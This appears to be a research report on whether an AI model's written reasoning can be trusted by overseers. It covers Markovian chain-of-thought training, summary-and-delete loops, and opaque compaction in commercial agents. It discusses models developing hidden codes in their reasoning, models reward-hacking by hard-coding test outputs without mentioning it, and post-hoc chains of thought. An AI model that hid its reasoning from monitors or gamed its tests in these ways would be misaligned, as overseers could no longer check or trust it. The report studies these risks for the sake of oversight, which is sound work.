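J(θ) = Σ u_θ(c | q) · R_θ(c)

where θ stands for the weights in training. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since the gradient of u equals u times the gradient of ln u, they can be written as averages over sampled chains:

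∇J = E[R · ∇ ln u_θ(CoT | q)] + E[∇ ln π_θ(answer | CoT)]

The average containing u trains the writer by making chains more probable the more reward they earned. The average containing π trains the reader to find the right answer in an existing text, and backpropagation works normally there because the text is fixed. The frozen copy contributes nothing to the reader's term because it does not depend on θ.

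Most reinforcement learning has no such term, because the reward comes from outside the model. In an earlier version of the method, from 2025, Viteri and colleagues also kept the reader frozen and trained only the writer. Training the two together has a drawback for an overseer, because they can adapt to each other's habits, whereas a frozen reader can't adapt.

### One training step

For each question, the program samples several chains of thought in parallel, obtains a chain from the frozen copy, and computes the rewards. It then standardises them within the batch:

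Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

The result, called the *advantage*, replaces R in the writer's term. The reader's term has a weight of 1 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.1. Training changes only small matrices added to the model's original weights, a common technique called LoRA.

The following example uses invented numbers and the earlier question about Carmen's puzzles, whose answer is 70. The frozen model writes "First work out how long the crosswords take". From that sentence, it gives the answer 70 a log-probability of −3.5, which is a probability of about 3%.

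| Sampled chain of thought | ln π(70 \| CoT) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70" | −0.2 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
| "The crosswords take 30 minutes and the sudokus 40" | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.83 |
| "Multiply each number of puzzles by its time and add" | −4.0 | −0.5 | −0.73 |
| "3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 45, 30 + 45 = 75" | −5.0 | −1.5 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 2.04. The update makes the two chains with positive advantages more probable and the other two less probable. Because all four chains answer the same question and are compared with the same frozen chain, the baseline of −3.5 shifts every reward equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the shift. The baseline would matter in a batch that mixed easy and hard questions, where a good chain for a hard question could otherwise get a negative advantage.

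The reader's term raises the probability of 70 after all four texts, even the one that ends in 75. Over many questions, this may teach the reader to infer more from incomplete texts and to discount common mistakes.

A chain consisting only of "The answer is 70" would probably score as high as the full working, or higher. The KL penalty is also too weak to rule out a useful code. Using "zebra" for 30 in the earlier example added 6.8 to the KL term, which is a penalty of 0.68 at a weight of 0.1. If the code word moved a chain from the third row's advantage to the first row's, the gain would be almost 1.9. The penalty does make training less likely to find such a code, which may be enough in practice. Viteri and colleagues also credit the general tendencies of gradient descent with keeping the text in natural language.

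### What it costs to lose the question

The main comparison is with a "non-Markovian" model that gets the same kind of training but sees the question as well as the chain of thought when it answers. Both models start from Llama 3.1 8B. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and the addition task is to add fifteen numbers below 100.

| Task | Untrained | Answers from the chain alone | Also sees the question | Difference |
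|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | −3.6 |

Most of the mean loss of 3.6 points comes from MMLU, and the mean isn't typical of any of the tasks. Three of the tasks show no measurable loss, since the confidence intervals on ARC-Challenge and SVAMP are about five points either way. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation for the loss on MMLU, because ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice. MMLU is more varied, and some of its questions come with long passages that may not fit into a short text.

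Even the two clear gaps may be partly due to luck. The intervals, about 2.5 points either way on GSM8K and MMLU, are as wide as the number of test questions alone would make them, so they leave out differences between training runs. In the 2025 version, three runs on GSM8K ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%. If runs still vary that much, a gap of six points between two models is weak evidence that Markovian training lowers accuracy. Other variants of the Markovian training came closer to the non-Markovian model. One scored 62.2% on GSM8K and another scored 62.8% on MMLU, though neither was the best on every task. In continuing Wikipedia articles, the Markovian model predicted the text better than the model that could see the article (an average log-likelihood of −2.56 against −2.90). Extra information can't make the best possible prediction worse, so at least that difference must come from how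 the training went.

Training can also fail outright. When Viteri and colleagues replaced the within-batch comparison with a running average of past rewards, accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP fell to 0%, although the model still learned addition. Qwen3 4B, trained with the standard method, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on addition.

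Much of what the model learns is to reach the result within the token limit and put it where the reader will find it. This improves the report, but the large gains over the untrained model that come from it are not evidence of better reasoning. Jia and Mu measured 55.3% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B without any such training, so a score of 19.6% reflects the format more than the model's ability. In one example from late in training, the question is about two frogs, one weighing 120 pounds and ten times as much as the other. The untrained model restates the problem, sets up an equation, and runs out of tokens. The trained model divides, subtracts, and concludes that "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest frog". On the addition task, the trained model does the addition, while the untrained model uses up its tokens on advice about how to add.

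### Damaging the text

To check that the reader depends on the chain, Viteri and colleagues damaged chains in five ways: deleting characters, replacing characters at random, changing digits, cutting text from the front and cutting text from the end. They applied each kind at five severities, to 1,024 examples each, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell:

drop = ln π(answer | CoT) − ln π(answer | damaged CoT)

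The Markovian models generally suffered larger drops than the non-Markovian ones, which could see the question while reading the damaged chain.

This result was close to guaranteed. Destroying the text must lower performance more for a reader that has only the text than for one that also has the question, provided the question is of some use. The test confirms that the program blocked the reader's access to the question, but it provides little evidence about how the reader uses the text.

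Addition was the exception for both Mistral 7B and Llama. Performance dropped less for the Markovian reader than for the non-Markovian one when the reasoning was damaged, so the difference between the two drops was negative. Seeing the fifteen numbers is little help to a model that can't add them without writing, so the non-Markovian reader needs its running totals too. Xin's models similarly could not redo a long series of swaps. This explains why the usual gap would disappear on addition, but not why it would reverse.

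A sample chain from the 2025 version shows the dependence more clearly than the averages do. Mistral adds fifteen numbers correctly up to 609, then writes "609 + 95 = 694", which is ten too low, and carries the error through to a total of 814 instead of 824. In Jia and Mu's experiments, a model that could see the question usually recovered from errors of this kind. A reader that has only this chain can check 694 only by redoing the addition, and if it trusts the last line, its answer will be wrong.

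It is less clear which part of the text the reader relies on. On addition, up to 90% of the chains in the 2025 version contained the correct total, and cutting only the last tenth of a chain noticeably hurt performance from early in training. The total usually comes at the end of the chain, so a reader that copied it and ignored the working would produce the same pattern. None of the five kinds of damage distinguishes copying the total from using the working, because changing digits at random affects both. A better test would change only an intermediate sum or only the last line.

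The size of a drop may also be a poor measure of how much a chain reveals. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared two models on questions where a hint had changed their answers. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But hiding the chain from the model changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen3-8B, so this measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gradient-based measures ranked them correctly.

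### What a weak reader can rule out

A writer and reader that train together could develop a shared code. To look for one, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's chains to three models that had taken no part in the training (Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019). As Llama's training went on, its chains on GSM8K also raised the probability that these models gave to the right answer. Results on Wikipedia text were similar. The argument for including GPT-2 is that such a weak model should be unable to pick up a sophisticated hidden code.

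Transfer of this kind is evidence against a code that only Llama's trained weights could decipher. If "zebra" had come to mean 30 during training, the word would not have told GPT-2 the number. But a gain for GPT-2 shows only that some of the useful information is in a form that other models can use. Llama might gain more than GPT-2 from the same text, and part of that difference could come from a code or from Llama being a better reader. These explanations are hard to separate using GPT-2, because it is also weak at reading ordinary English. A strong model from another family would be a better check.

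*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that chains of thought transfer incompletely between models. A judge model tried to predict other models' answers with the help of a chain of thought. Llama's chains raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama, but by only 18.2 on average when it was predicting other models. This gap can arise even if the chains contain no hidden code, because a chain that ends in one of Llama's own mistakes helps the judge predict Llama but misleads it about other models.

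The more ordinary worry is that the weak reader is copying. GPT-2 is poor at arithmetic word problems, so when a chain ends with "108 more pounds", the simplest explanation of GPT-2's improvement is that it copied the number 108. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), which transplants one model's reasoning into another, acknowledges the same weakness, that an explanation may contain the answer instead of leading to it. Copying a stated answer doesn't threaten premise 3, since the words have their ordinary meaning. But if the reader is copying, successful transfer is no evidence about the working above the answer, which is the part an overseer would usually want to read.

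The formal argument in the 2025 version of *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* relies on the chain being shorter than the text the reader has to predict, so that the writer can't simply put the prediction into the chain. The Wikipedia task met this condition, with 50 tokens of reasoning for 100 tokens of article. Arithmetic doesn't, because an answer such as "108" is far shorter than its chain. Viteri and colleagues reply that the model can't easily predict the answer without reasoning first, so in practice it still writes out the steps. This is convincing for a small model and a hard sum, but less so as models get better at solving problems without writing.

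The Wikipedia chains have a different limitation. In the published example, from an article on programmed cell death, the trained model writes "Compressed text:" and then more or less repeats the opening of the article. This summary helps the reader predict what comes next, but it contains hardly any reasoning that an overseer could inspect.

Viteri and colleagues suggest asking people to predict the answer from the chain alone, and using their success as a training signal, but their own tests used other models instead of people.

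### Sufficient for the answer, silent about the rest

Viteri and colleagues aim for a text that suffices for the answer, and they do not require it to mirror the model's internal computation. The reward depends only on whether the reader arrives at the right answer, so it does not distinguish the working that the writer used from a textbook solution composed afterwards.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether a model's hidden states already contain the answer to a yes-or-no question before the model starts writing its chain of thought. It tries to predict the final answer with a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. If the probe succeeds, the chain may be a justification for a conclusion the model had already reached.

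However, a probe may detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applied a similar method to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on multiple-choice questions and failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the answer is readable early on. In 432 cases where the model was about to mention an option it would not finally choose, the probe identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer 30.3% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The paper treats these figures as descriptive only, because one of its control tests failed in this setting.

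Whether the Markovian models work out their answers while writing the chain probably depends on the task. The untrained Llama got 1% of the additions right, so it probably can't compute the total before it writes the running sums. Many science questions require a fact that the model may be able to recall immediately, so it could easily have the answer before it writes the chain.

### Later variations

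The closest later studies change the method rather than repeat it. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also want the question to affect the answer only through the chain of thought, but they hesitate to train a model on the chain alone from the start, warning that this could produce chains that simply reveal the answer. Instead, they fine-tune the model on worked examples, including some in which a different chain leads to a different answer and some without the question. When the fine-tuned model answers, they leave the question in place but stop the answer tokens from attending to it.

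They also tried deleting the question from the fine-tuned model's context before it answered. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 85.6% with deletion and 86.8% with blocked attention, a difference of six questions out of 500. The untuned model, again Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.2% with everything in view. These results agree with the finding that removing the question barely lowers accuracy on this test, but the condition here was milder because the answer options stayed in view. On true-or-false questions, Wang and colleagues blocked only 80% of the question, because a model that can't access the statement may be unable to identify what it has to judge. Accuracy was 76.6%, and fell to 71.4% when they blocked the whole question.

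Blocking the answer tokens from attending to the question also still lets information about it reach them indirectly, because they can use the chain's KV cache entries, which the model computed while attending to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but count such information as part of the chain, although an overseer can read only the chain's words.

Their measurements nevertheless favour blocked attention over deletion, but the comparison is a poor reason to prefer it until one result is explained. When the researchers swapped in a different question and kept the chain, the answer changed in 18.0% of cases with deletion and 0.8% with blocked attention. A deleted question can't influence the answer, so the changes under deletion must come from something else, perhaps the answer options or the randomness of sampling.

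Jia and colleagues intervene only in the weight updates during training. Their models can attend to the question while writing the chain of thought and the answer, and they earn rewards in the usual way. One version of the method stops the answer from attending to the question during the update. Another, called CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight changes.

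Their experiment on repairing faulty programs is especially relevant to premise 4. The reward depended on tests that the models could see, and the models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models almost never mentioned the table in their chain of thought. With three of the four interventions, they mentioned it much more often but kept cheating. In a separate mathematics experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy. The model still followed wrong hints about as often as it did with ordinary training, but its chains of thought kept showing the hints' influence, which became less and less visible under ordinary training.

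So making a model pass information through its text can bring out something an overseer would want to know, even though no one rewarded the model for disclosing it. Jia and colleagues used a modest measure of this, though. They counted a chain as revealing the trick if it contained code for the lookup table, even if the chain called the table a bug fix. One would expect to find that code if the model drafts its solution in the chain, because the code that the model needed for its answer was also the information that the overseer wanted.

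Viteri and colleagues trained writers with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, which did most of their computation in the text they passed to the reader. When such a writer adds fifteen numbers, it has to write out the running totals to reach the answer itself, before the reader can use them. A writer that reasons in hidden vectors could finish the sum before producing a word. It would then earn the full reward for writing only the total, so training would no longer push it to include the steps in its Markovian chains.

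## Carrying only a summary from one stretch of reasoning to the next

Viteri and colleagues put one text bottleneck between a chain of thought and an answer. Several newer designs repeat the step, so that long reasoning passes through many bottlenecks in a row. The model reasons for a segment and writes a summary, the program deletes the segment, and the model continues from the summary. With q for the question, rᵢ for the reasoning in segment i, and sᵢ for the summary at its end, each round is

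(q, sᵢ₋₁) → rᵢ → sᵢ

and the loop stops when the model writes an answer instead of another summary.

Engineers build these loops mainly to save computation. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its context, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. If the reasoning becomes S times as long, this computation grows by a factor of S² in one continuous chain, but only by S in segments of fixed size. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for more than 90,000 tokens on average would take 27 months of H100 chip time with continuous chains and 7 months with segments. Engineers also build these loops because many models reason worse as their context fills up.

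The models in this section reason in written text rather than hidden vectors, so an overseer could read a saved copy of each segment even after the program deletes it from the model's context. The loops can test whether a short text can hold everything that long reasoning needs to continue, and how training changes that text.

### What each design passes on

Delethink, the method of Aghajohari and colleagues, carries over a piece of the reasoning itself. In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own summaries. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that searches for information and rewrites its notes at every turn. In TruSuCo ("Truncate, Summarize, Continue"), from *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026), a second model writes the summaries.

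| Design | What the next segment receives | Who writes the carried text | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink | The question, the first 100 tokens of reasoning, the last 4,000 or so tokens | The reasoning model, as part of its reasoning | A correct final answer |
| InftyThink+ | The question and the latest summary | The reasoning model | A correct final answer, optionally in few segments |
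| MEM1 | The question, the latest notes, the latest search query and its raw result | The reasoning model | Success at the task |
| TruSuCo | The question, several summaries, the last 128 tokens | A separate summariser | Predictions that match those from the full history |

All four keep the question in context, so the reader could in principle redo the earlier work. Doing so would use its token budget, however, and a solution that took 20,000 tokens doesn't fit into one segment. The reader therefore depends on the carried text because the earlier work is long, not because the inputs are missing, and length is the weaker of the two grounds for premise 2.

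### Keeping the end of the trace

In Delethink, the model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. The program then starts a new context with the question, the first 100 tokens of the original reasoning (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. It clears the KV cache and recomputes it from this text, so no hidden state from the deleted part survives. With five segments, the model can think for 24,000 tokens.

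Reinforcement learning encourages the model to summarize without being told to. It rewards runs that end in a correct answer, and a run is more likely to succeed if the model restates what it needs before the cut. Aghajohari and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty, so only the model's existing habits kept the carried text in ordinary language.

On three mathematics competitions, the trained model matched or beat a model trained with continuous chains of 24,000 tokens. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 points lower, so the later segments improved the results. Halving both the segment size and the carried text lowered performance slightly. Segments of 2,000 tokens lowered it further, but the model still improved during training.

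More surprisingly, existing models could work this way without being trained to. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two much larger open models, came close to their usual scores with segments of 16,000 tokens. Chains of thought apparently repeat their essential contents often enough that the last few thousand tokens contain them. Crossword puzzles are harder because the words already found can take up more space than the retained text allows, and the untrained approach began to reach its limits on them.

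The text that Delethink carries over is part of the reasoning rather than a description of it, so it can hardly misdescribe the reasoning. But this works only for a model that reasons in text. If the model reasoned in hidden vectors, the end of a segment would consist of vectors, and carrying them over would defeat the purpose of the bottleneck.

### Summaries that a model writes for itself

InftyThink+ is closer to the proposal that this report began with. The model decides when to stop and summarise, and the next segment receives only the question and the latest summary. To teach the format, Yan and colleagues cut existing chains of thought into pieces of at most 6,000 tokens, had another model write summaries of up to 1,000 tokens, and fine-tuned their model on the result. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In one version they multiplied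 this by

1 − ((n − 1) / 5)²

where n is the number of segments, at most five. A correct answer then earns 1 in one segment, 0.84 in three and 0.36 in five.

Every token in a run gets the same advantage, so a good first summary gets credit for a correct answer several segments later. A careless summary also gets credit if the model happens to repair its gaps.

On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 hard problems, reinforcement learning raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model using InftyThink+ from 29.5% to 50.9%. With ordinary continuous chains, the same model improved from 26.7% to 38.8%. The InftyThink+ model generated about 23,000 tokens per problem, compared with 18,000 for the other, which may explain part of the gap. On a 4-billion-parameter model the advantage was smaller: InftyThink+ averaged 58.7% over four benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for continuous chains.

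Two further experiments replace either the writer or the reader of the summaries. In one, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's summaries with ones that an outside model wrote from the same reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, this raised the AIME score from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterwards, it lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%, and two other competitions showed the same reversal. They conclude that the model had learned to write better summaries. It may also have learned to read its own style, or its writing and reading may have adapted to each other in ways that a person reading the summaries would miss. But the drop is less than one problem out of 30. Since the trained model does nearly as well with the outside model's plain English, it can't depend heavily on a private code.

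In the other experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the trained model's summaries to the original 1.5-billion-parameter model and had it finish the problems. It did noticeably worse. They take this to mean that models have to learn how to continue from a summary, but the original model was also much weaker at mathematics, as GPT-2 was in Viteri and colleagues' test. Neither experiment changes a result within a summary to see whether the later reasoning follows it.

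Zhou and colleagues apply the loop to an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. At each turn the model writes its notes and a search query, and the program appends the result. The model writes new notes from the old notes, the query and the result, and then the program deletes all three. A fact from an earlier turn can reach the answer only through the notes, unless the agent searches for it again.

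Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that combined two questions and tested it on prompts with up to sixteen. With sixteen questions, it answered an average of 1.97 correctly, while a model twice its size without this training answered 0.57 and used about four times as much context. The trained model did barely better with sixteen questions than with eight, when it answered 1.87 correctly. In some of the notes the paper prints, the model keeps a separate record for each question and states what is still missing.

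In a simulated web shop, the same deletions lowered the score of GPT-4o, which had no training for them, from 25.5 to 13.8. A MEM1 model trained in the shop scored 70.9. That training must account for much of the difference between the two models, but the fall in GPT-4o's score shows that a capable model doesn't automatically write good enough notes for its next step.

For efficiency, the training program calculates its updates on all the turns joined into one sequence, blocking each token's attention to anything deleted before the model wrote that token. Traces of a deleted search result can still reach later tokens through the hidden states of the notes, as with the blocked attention of Wang, Yao and colleagues. This path should exist only in the training calculation, because the agent works from a shortened prompt when it runs.

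Unlike ordinary summarising, these designs delete the earlier reasoning. In *ReSum*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reward a model for summarising partway through its chain of thought but leave the rest of the chain in view. In a pilot study, they cut off chains that had led to wrong answers and let the model continue, with or without an inserted phrase such as "In summary". The phrase raised the accuracy of the continuations by up to 30%. Summarising can therefore help a model that still has access to all its earlier reasoning, so an improvement from summarising does not by itself show that later steps depend on the summary.

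### A reward for the summary alone

When training rewards only the final answer, a summary gets credit or blame for everything that happens after it. Cao and Xie wanted a reward that measures the summary's own contribution. In TruSuCo, which they presented in November 2026, the *solver* does the reasoning and never changes. A separate summariser learns to write a state S that can replace the longer context C, under the condition

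π(· | S) ≈ π(· | C), with S much shorter than C

where π gives the solver's probabilities for what it writes next. In words, the solver should continue from the summary as it would have continued from the full history. The condition applies only while C is short enough for the solver to reason reliably, because there is no point in imitating a model that has lost its way.

This condition is stricter than sufficiency because it requires the same continuation, mistakes included, not just an equally good result. The summariser is likewise instructed not to fix anything that looks wrong. This helps an overseer, because a summary that silently corrected the reasoning would hide the errors.

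The training reward, called Delta-KL, turns the condition into a number:

1. The solver reasons about a question for 4,096 tokens.
2. From this full history, it writes eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, which the program stores.
3. The summariser reads all but the last 128 tokens of the history and writes a summary of at most 512 tokens. The summary and the last 128 tokens form the state.
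4. The program feeds the stored continuations to the solver token by token, once after the full history and once after the state, and compares the probabilities:

Δ(state) = log p(token | state) − log p(token | full history)

If the state makes a token less probable than the full history does, Δ is negative. The average of Δ over the continuations estimates the negative KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, so a perfect state would score 0.

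Cao and Xie found in practice that this average strongly favours copying the end of the history. Most tokens depend on the last few lines and can be predicted very well from a verbatim copy of them. The summary is there for the few tokens that depend on something established much earlier, but those tokens hardly affect the average.

Their remedy is to find out where copying fails and count only those places. They compute Δ for a state that consists of the last 640 tokens of the history, the same length as a summary plus its tail, and weight each token by

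w = max(0, −Δ(copied tail))

The reward for one continuation is then

Σ w × min(Δ(state), 0) / Σ w

and the program averages this over the continuations. Replacing positive values of Δ with zero prevents gains on some tokens from making up for losses on others. A summary that runs into its length limit loses a further point.

As a hypothetical example, suppose nine out of ten tokens finish a sum already under way and the tenth names the next problem in a list.

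| State | Probability of each routine token | Probability of the token that needs the history | Plain average of Δ | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied tail | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.14 | −1.39 |
| Summary | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.38 | −0.13 |

The copy scores better than the summary on the plain average. The weights are zero for the nine routine tokens, because the copy predicts them as well as the full history does, so the summary scores much better on the weighted average.

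The method needs neither correct answers nor a stronger model to learn from. Training took 80 steps on about 2,500 questions, which for the larger version meant five to six hours on three chips. But the reward depends only on the next 1,024 tokens. Including a fact that the solver will need 20,000 tokens later isn't rewarded unless the fact also affects what the solver writes within that span. A fact that never affects the solver's writing is never rewarded, even if an overseer might want to know it.

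### Sixty-four multiplications

Cao and Xie first tested the idea on 24 lists of 64 separate multiplications, such as 730 × 74. The solver, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, had to work through each list in order and was run 16 times on each list. Every 2,048 tokens, the program cut the solver's reasoning and replaced it with the question and a state of at most 256 tokens.

| What the solver continued from, besides the question | Correct answers |
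|---|---|
| Everything it had written | 46.9% |
| The first 100 and last 156 tokens (Delethink) | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| The trained summariser's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A statement written by a fixed rule and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Without truncation, the solver got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, although they were no harder than the first ones and unrelated to them. Simply copying the last 256 tokens gained 27 points, so most of the improvement came from shortening the context. Untrained summaries did slightly worse than copying. Training the summariser added 9 points and closed more than half of the gap between the untrained summaries and the rule-written statement, which listed the finished problems, some recent answers and the current problem.

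In 90.0% of cases, the trained summariser recorded which problems were done, compared with 51.8% for the untrained one. The recorded position was correct in 84.0% of all trained summaries and 46.4% of all untrained ones. In one run, the first cut fell in the middle of Problem 13. The untrained summariser wrote down only the current product, 667 × 34. The solver finished it, gave 22,678 as its final answer and stopped, with 51 problems left. The trained summariser also recorded that Problems 1 through 12 were done, and the solver went on to get 63 of the 64 problems right. Over all runs, the solver gave the current product as its final answer 8.6% of the time with untrained summaries and 1.0% with trained ones.

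Here a plain English statement affected what the solver did next through its ordinary meaning. But the report needs to carry very little information for this task. The whole list of problems stays in view and no answer depends on another, so the solver only needs to learn its position in the list from the summary, which takes six bits for 64 possible positions.

It is also unclear whether the number itself mattered. "Problems 1 through 12 are done" gives the solver's position, but it also implies that more problems remain, and any sentence with that implication might have kept the solver going. An experimenter could test this by changing 12 to 20. If the solver then skipped to Problem 21, it would be using the number and not just the implication that problems remain.

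The trained summary in this example also includes the sentence "All answers are verified via two methods where possible." The solver can continue with Problem 13 without this claim, and Delta-KL doesn't measure whether the claim is true.

### Benchmark gains and the accuracy of the summaries

On harder tasks, Cao and Xie gave every method a budget of 32,000 solver tokens. The tasks were competition mathematics, with two different solvers, and three kinds of puzzle: Zebra (working out who lives in which house), Sokoban (pushing boxes onto goals) and Futoshiki (filling a grid of numbers under inequality constraints). The trained summariser beat both continuous reasoning and untrained summaries in all nine comparisons. These are some of the results for the 4-billion-parameter solver:

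| Task | Continuous reasoning | Untrained summaries | Delethink | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4% | 59.6% | 58.6% | 61.1% |
| All mathematics | 40.4% | 45.0% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| Zebra | 48.1% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 45.9% | 46.1% |

The Delethink column uses only the truncation rule, without the training that normally goes with it. In mathematics, training the summariser added 1.5 points. This gain disappeared with a budget of 128,000 tokens, perhaps because the solver had time to rediscover whatever a poor summary left out, but the lead over continuous reasoning grew to about 10 points on AIME. The summary's content mattered more in the puzzles. In Sokoban, the solver decides early how to number the squares and notes where the goals are. A good summary keeps this information, which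 is often missing from the last few thousand tokens.

Because the reasoning is text, a program can check the summaries against it. Cao and Xie extracted facts such as numbers, coordinates and moves from 512 stretches of reasoning per task and looked for them in the summaries.

| Task (4-billion-parameter solver) | Facts kept: untrained → trained | Unsupported or conflicting facts: untrained → trained |
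|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22% → 27% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Zebra | 23% → 38% | 20.7% → 6.7% |
| Sokoban | 53% → 59% | 3.3% → 0.9% |
| Futoshiki | 33% → 57% | 12.3% → 2.4% |

Training a summary to be useful to its reader also made it more accurate, although the training didn't reward accuracy. This is encouraging for premise 3. Accuracy improved partly because the trained summaries hit the length limit much less often, but brevity wasn't enough. A summariser that learned only to stay within the limit lowered the solver's AIME score to 48.1%, compared with 55.3% for the untrained summariser and 59.3% for one trained with the full reward.

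A geometry problem shows how an inaccurate summary can mislead the solver. The solver had found the centres of the circles around three triangles and was still working on a fourth. The untrained summariser listed all four centres as found, giving the fourth the coordinates of the third. The solver used those false coordinates and reached a wrong answer after 22,410 tokens. The trained summariser wrote that the fourth centre was unfinished, although it also wrote that all the centres were done. The solver then found the fourth centre and answered correctly. Cao and Xie chose their examples from the problems where training helped most, so this one doesn't show how often such errors occur.

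False conclusions can spread even when the model can still see the question. Reasoning Cache, one of the methods that Cao and Xie compared, makes repeated attempts at a problem and passes a written record from each to the next. On Futoshiki, a mistaken conclusion that the puzzle had no solution entered the record, and later attempts relied on the record and repeated the error.

Probably none of this counts as evidence about self-reports, because the summariser is a different model from the solver and sees only the text that the solver wrote. It is told to write in the first person and in the solver's style, and every summary opens with "Okay, so let me recap where I am." The program inserts each summary into the solver's unfinished reasoning, so the solver continues as if it had written the words itself. An overseer who read "I" in such a summary would be reading one model's paraphrase of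 another. One benefit of the separation is that the solver never changes, so it can't learn a new code. But the summariser can report only what the solver put into words, so the method has no text to summarise if the reasoning happens in hidden vectors.

### Compaction in deployed agents

Commercial agents already use a version of this loop. A coding agent may work for hours and read far more text than fits in its context, so the program running it replaces the agent's history with something shorter. Developers call this *compaction*.

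Anthropic's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes the basic procedure. When the input exceeds a set number of tokens, Claude generates a summary, the program puts it into a "compaction block", and the model continues from there. On later requests, the program drops every message before the block. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, customers can also request compaction at any time or supply their own summariser.

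When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compacts a conversation, it replaces the conversation with a structured summary, but the model also receives other material. According to Anthropic, most of what was loaded at the start of the session reloads automatically, and the program re-reads up to five files right after compaction. This is sensible for programming, since the files contain the work. But under the definition of dependence, any of these files that the agent has edited is a side route, because it can carry results of the earlier reasoning to the model outside the summary.

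Some tools deliberately let a model keep information outside the summary. Inspect, the UK AISI's program for testing AI models, can warn a model before compaction so that it saves important content to a separate memory.

At least two providers pass on a state that their users can't read. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run, and describes it as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. Other parts of the conversation can remain beside it, as the user's request does, in plain text, in an example in OpenAI's API reference. According to an earlier version of the documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while a single item replaces the model's replies, tool results and reasoning and preserves the model's "latent understanding".

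xAI's *Context Compaction*, the equivalent guide for the Grok models, likewise describes a single opaque item, which holds the system prompts, attached files, earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the conversation. Users may store the item but should not try to parse or change it.

Despite the phrase "latent understanding", these items more likely contain encrypted text than hidden states. OpenAI calls the result a summary in its instructions for triggering compaction manually. xAI says the restored state is roughly as long as the system prompts plus the tokens that the compacting model wrote. It also recommends a smaller, faster model for frequent compaction, which would work with text but normally not with hidden states, because one model's hidden states are normally useless to another. A smaller model's summary would not be a self-report, for the same reason as in TruSuCo.

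If the items are text, the companies can presumably decrypt and monitor them, but a customer or an outside investigator cannot. Outsiders also cannot edit the state to test whether the agent depends on it, because xAI rules out any modification. The same limit affects safety testing. Inspect lets evaluators use the providers' own compaction, which the UK AISI describes as compressing the conversation into a "provider-specific representation". An evaluator who uses it for an agent with an encrypted state can observe what the agent does after compaction, but not the text it is working from.

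## Adding written reports to models that reason in hidden vectors

Anyone who keeps a copy of deleted written reasoning can compare it with its summary, as Cao and Xie did. When a model reasons in hidden vectors, there is no readable original to compare with the report, which puts the reasoning into words for the first time.

No published system seems to do exactly what the proposal calls for, but several from 2025 and 2026 implement parts of it. They differ mainly in whether any later step takes the text as input, and in what else the later steps have access to.

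### The design and its settings

One round of the full design would go like this:

1. The program gives the model the latest report and possibly the question.
2. The model takes k latent steps, feeding each top-layer vector back in as the next input.
3. The model writes a report of at most m tokens.
4. The program deletes all hidden state and opens a new context with the report's text.

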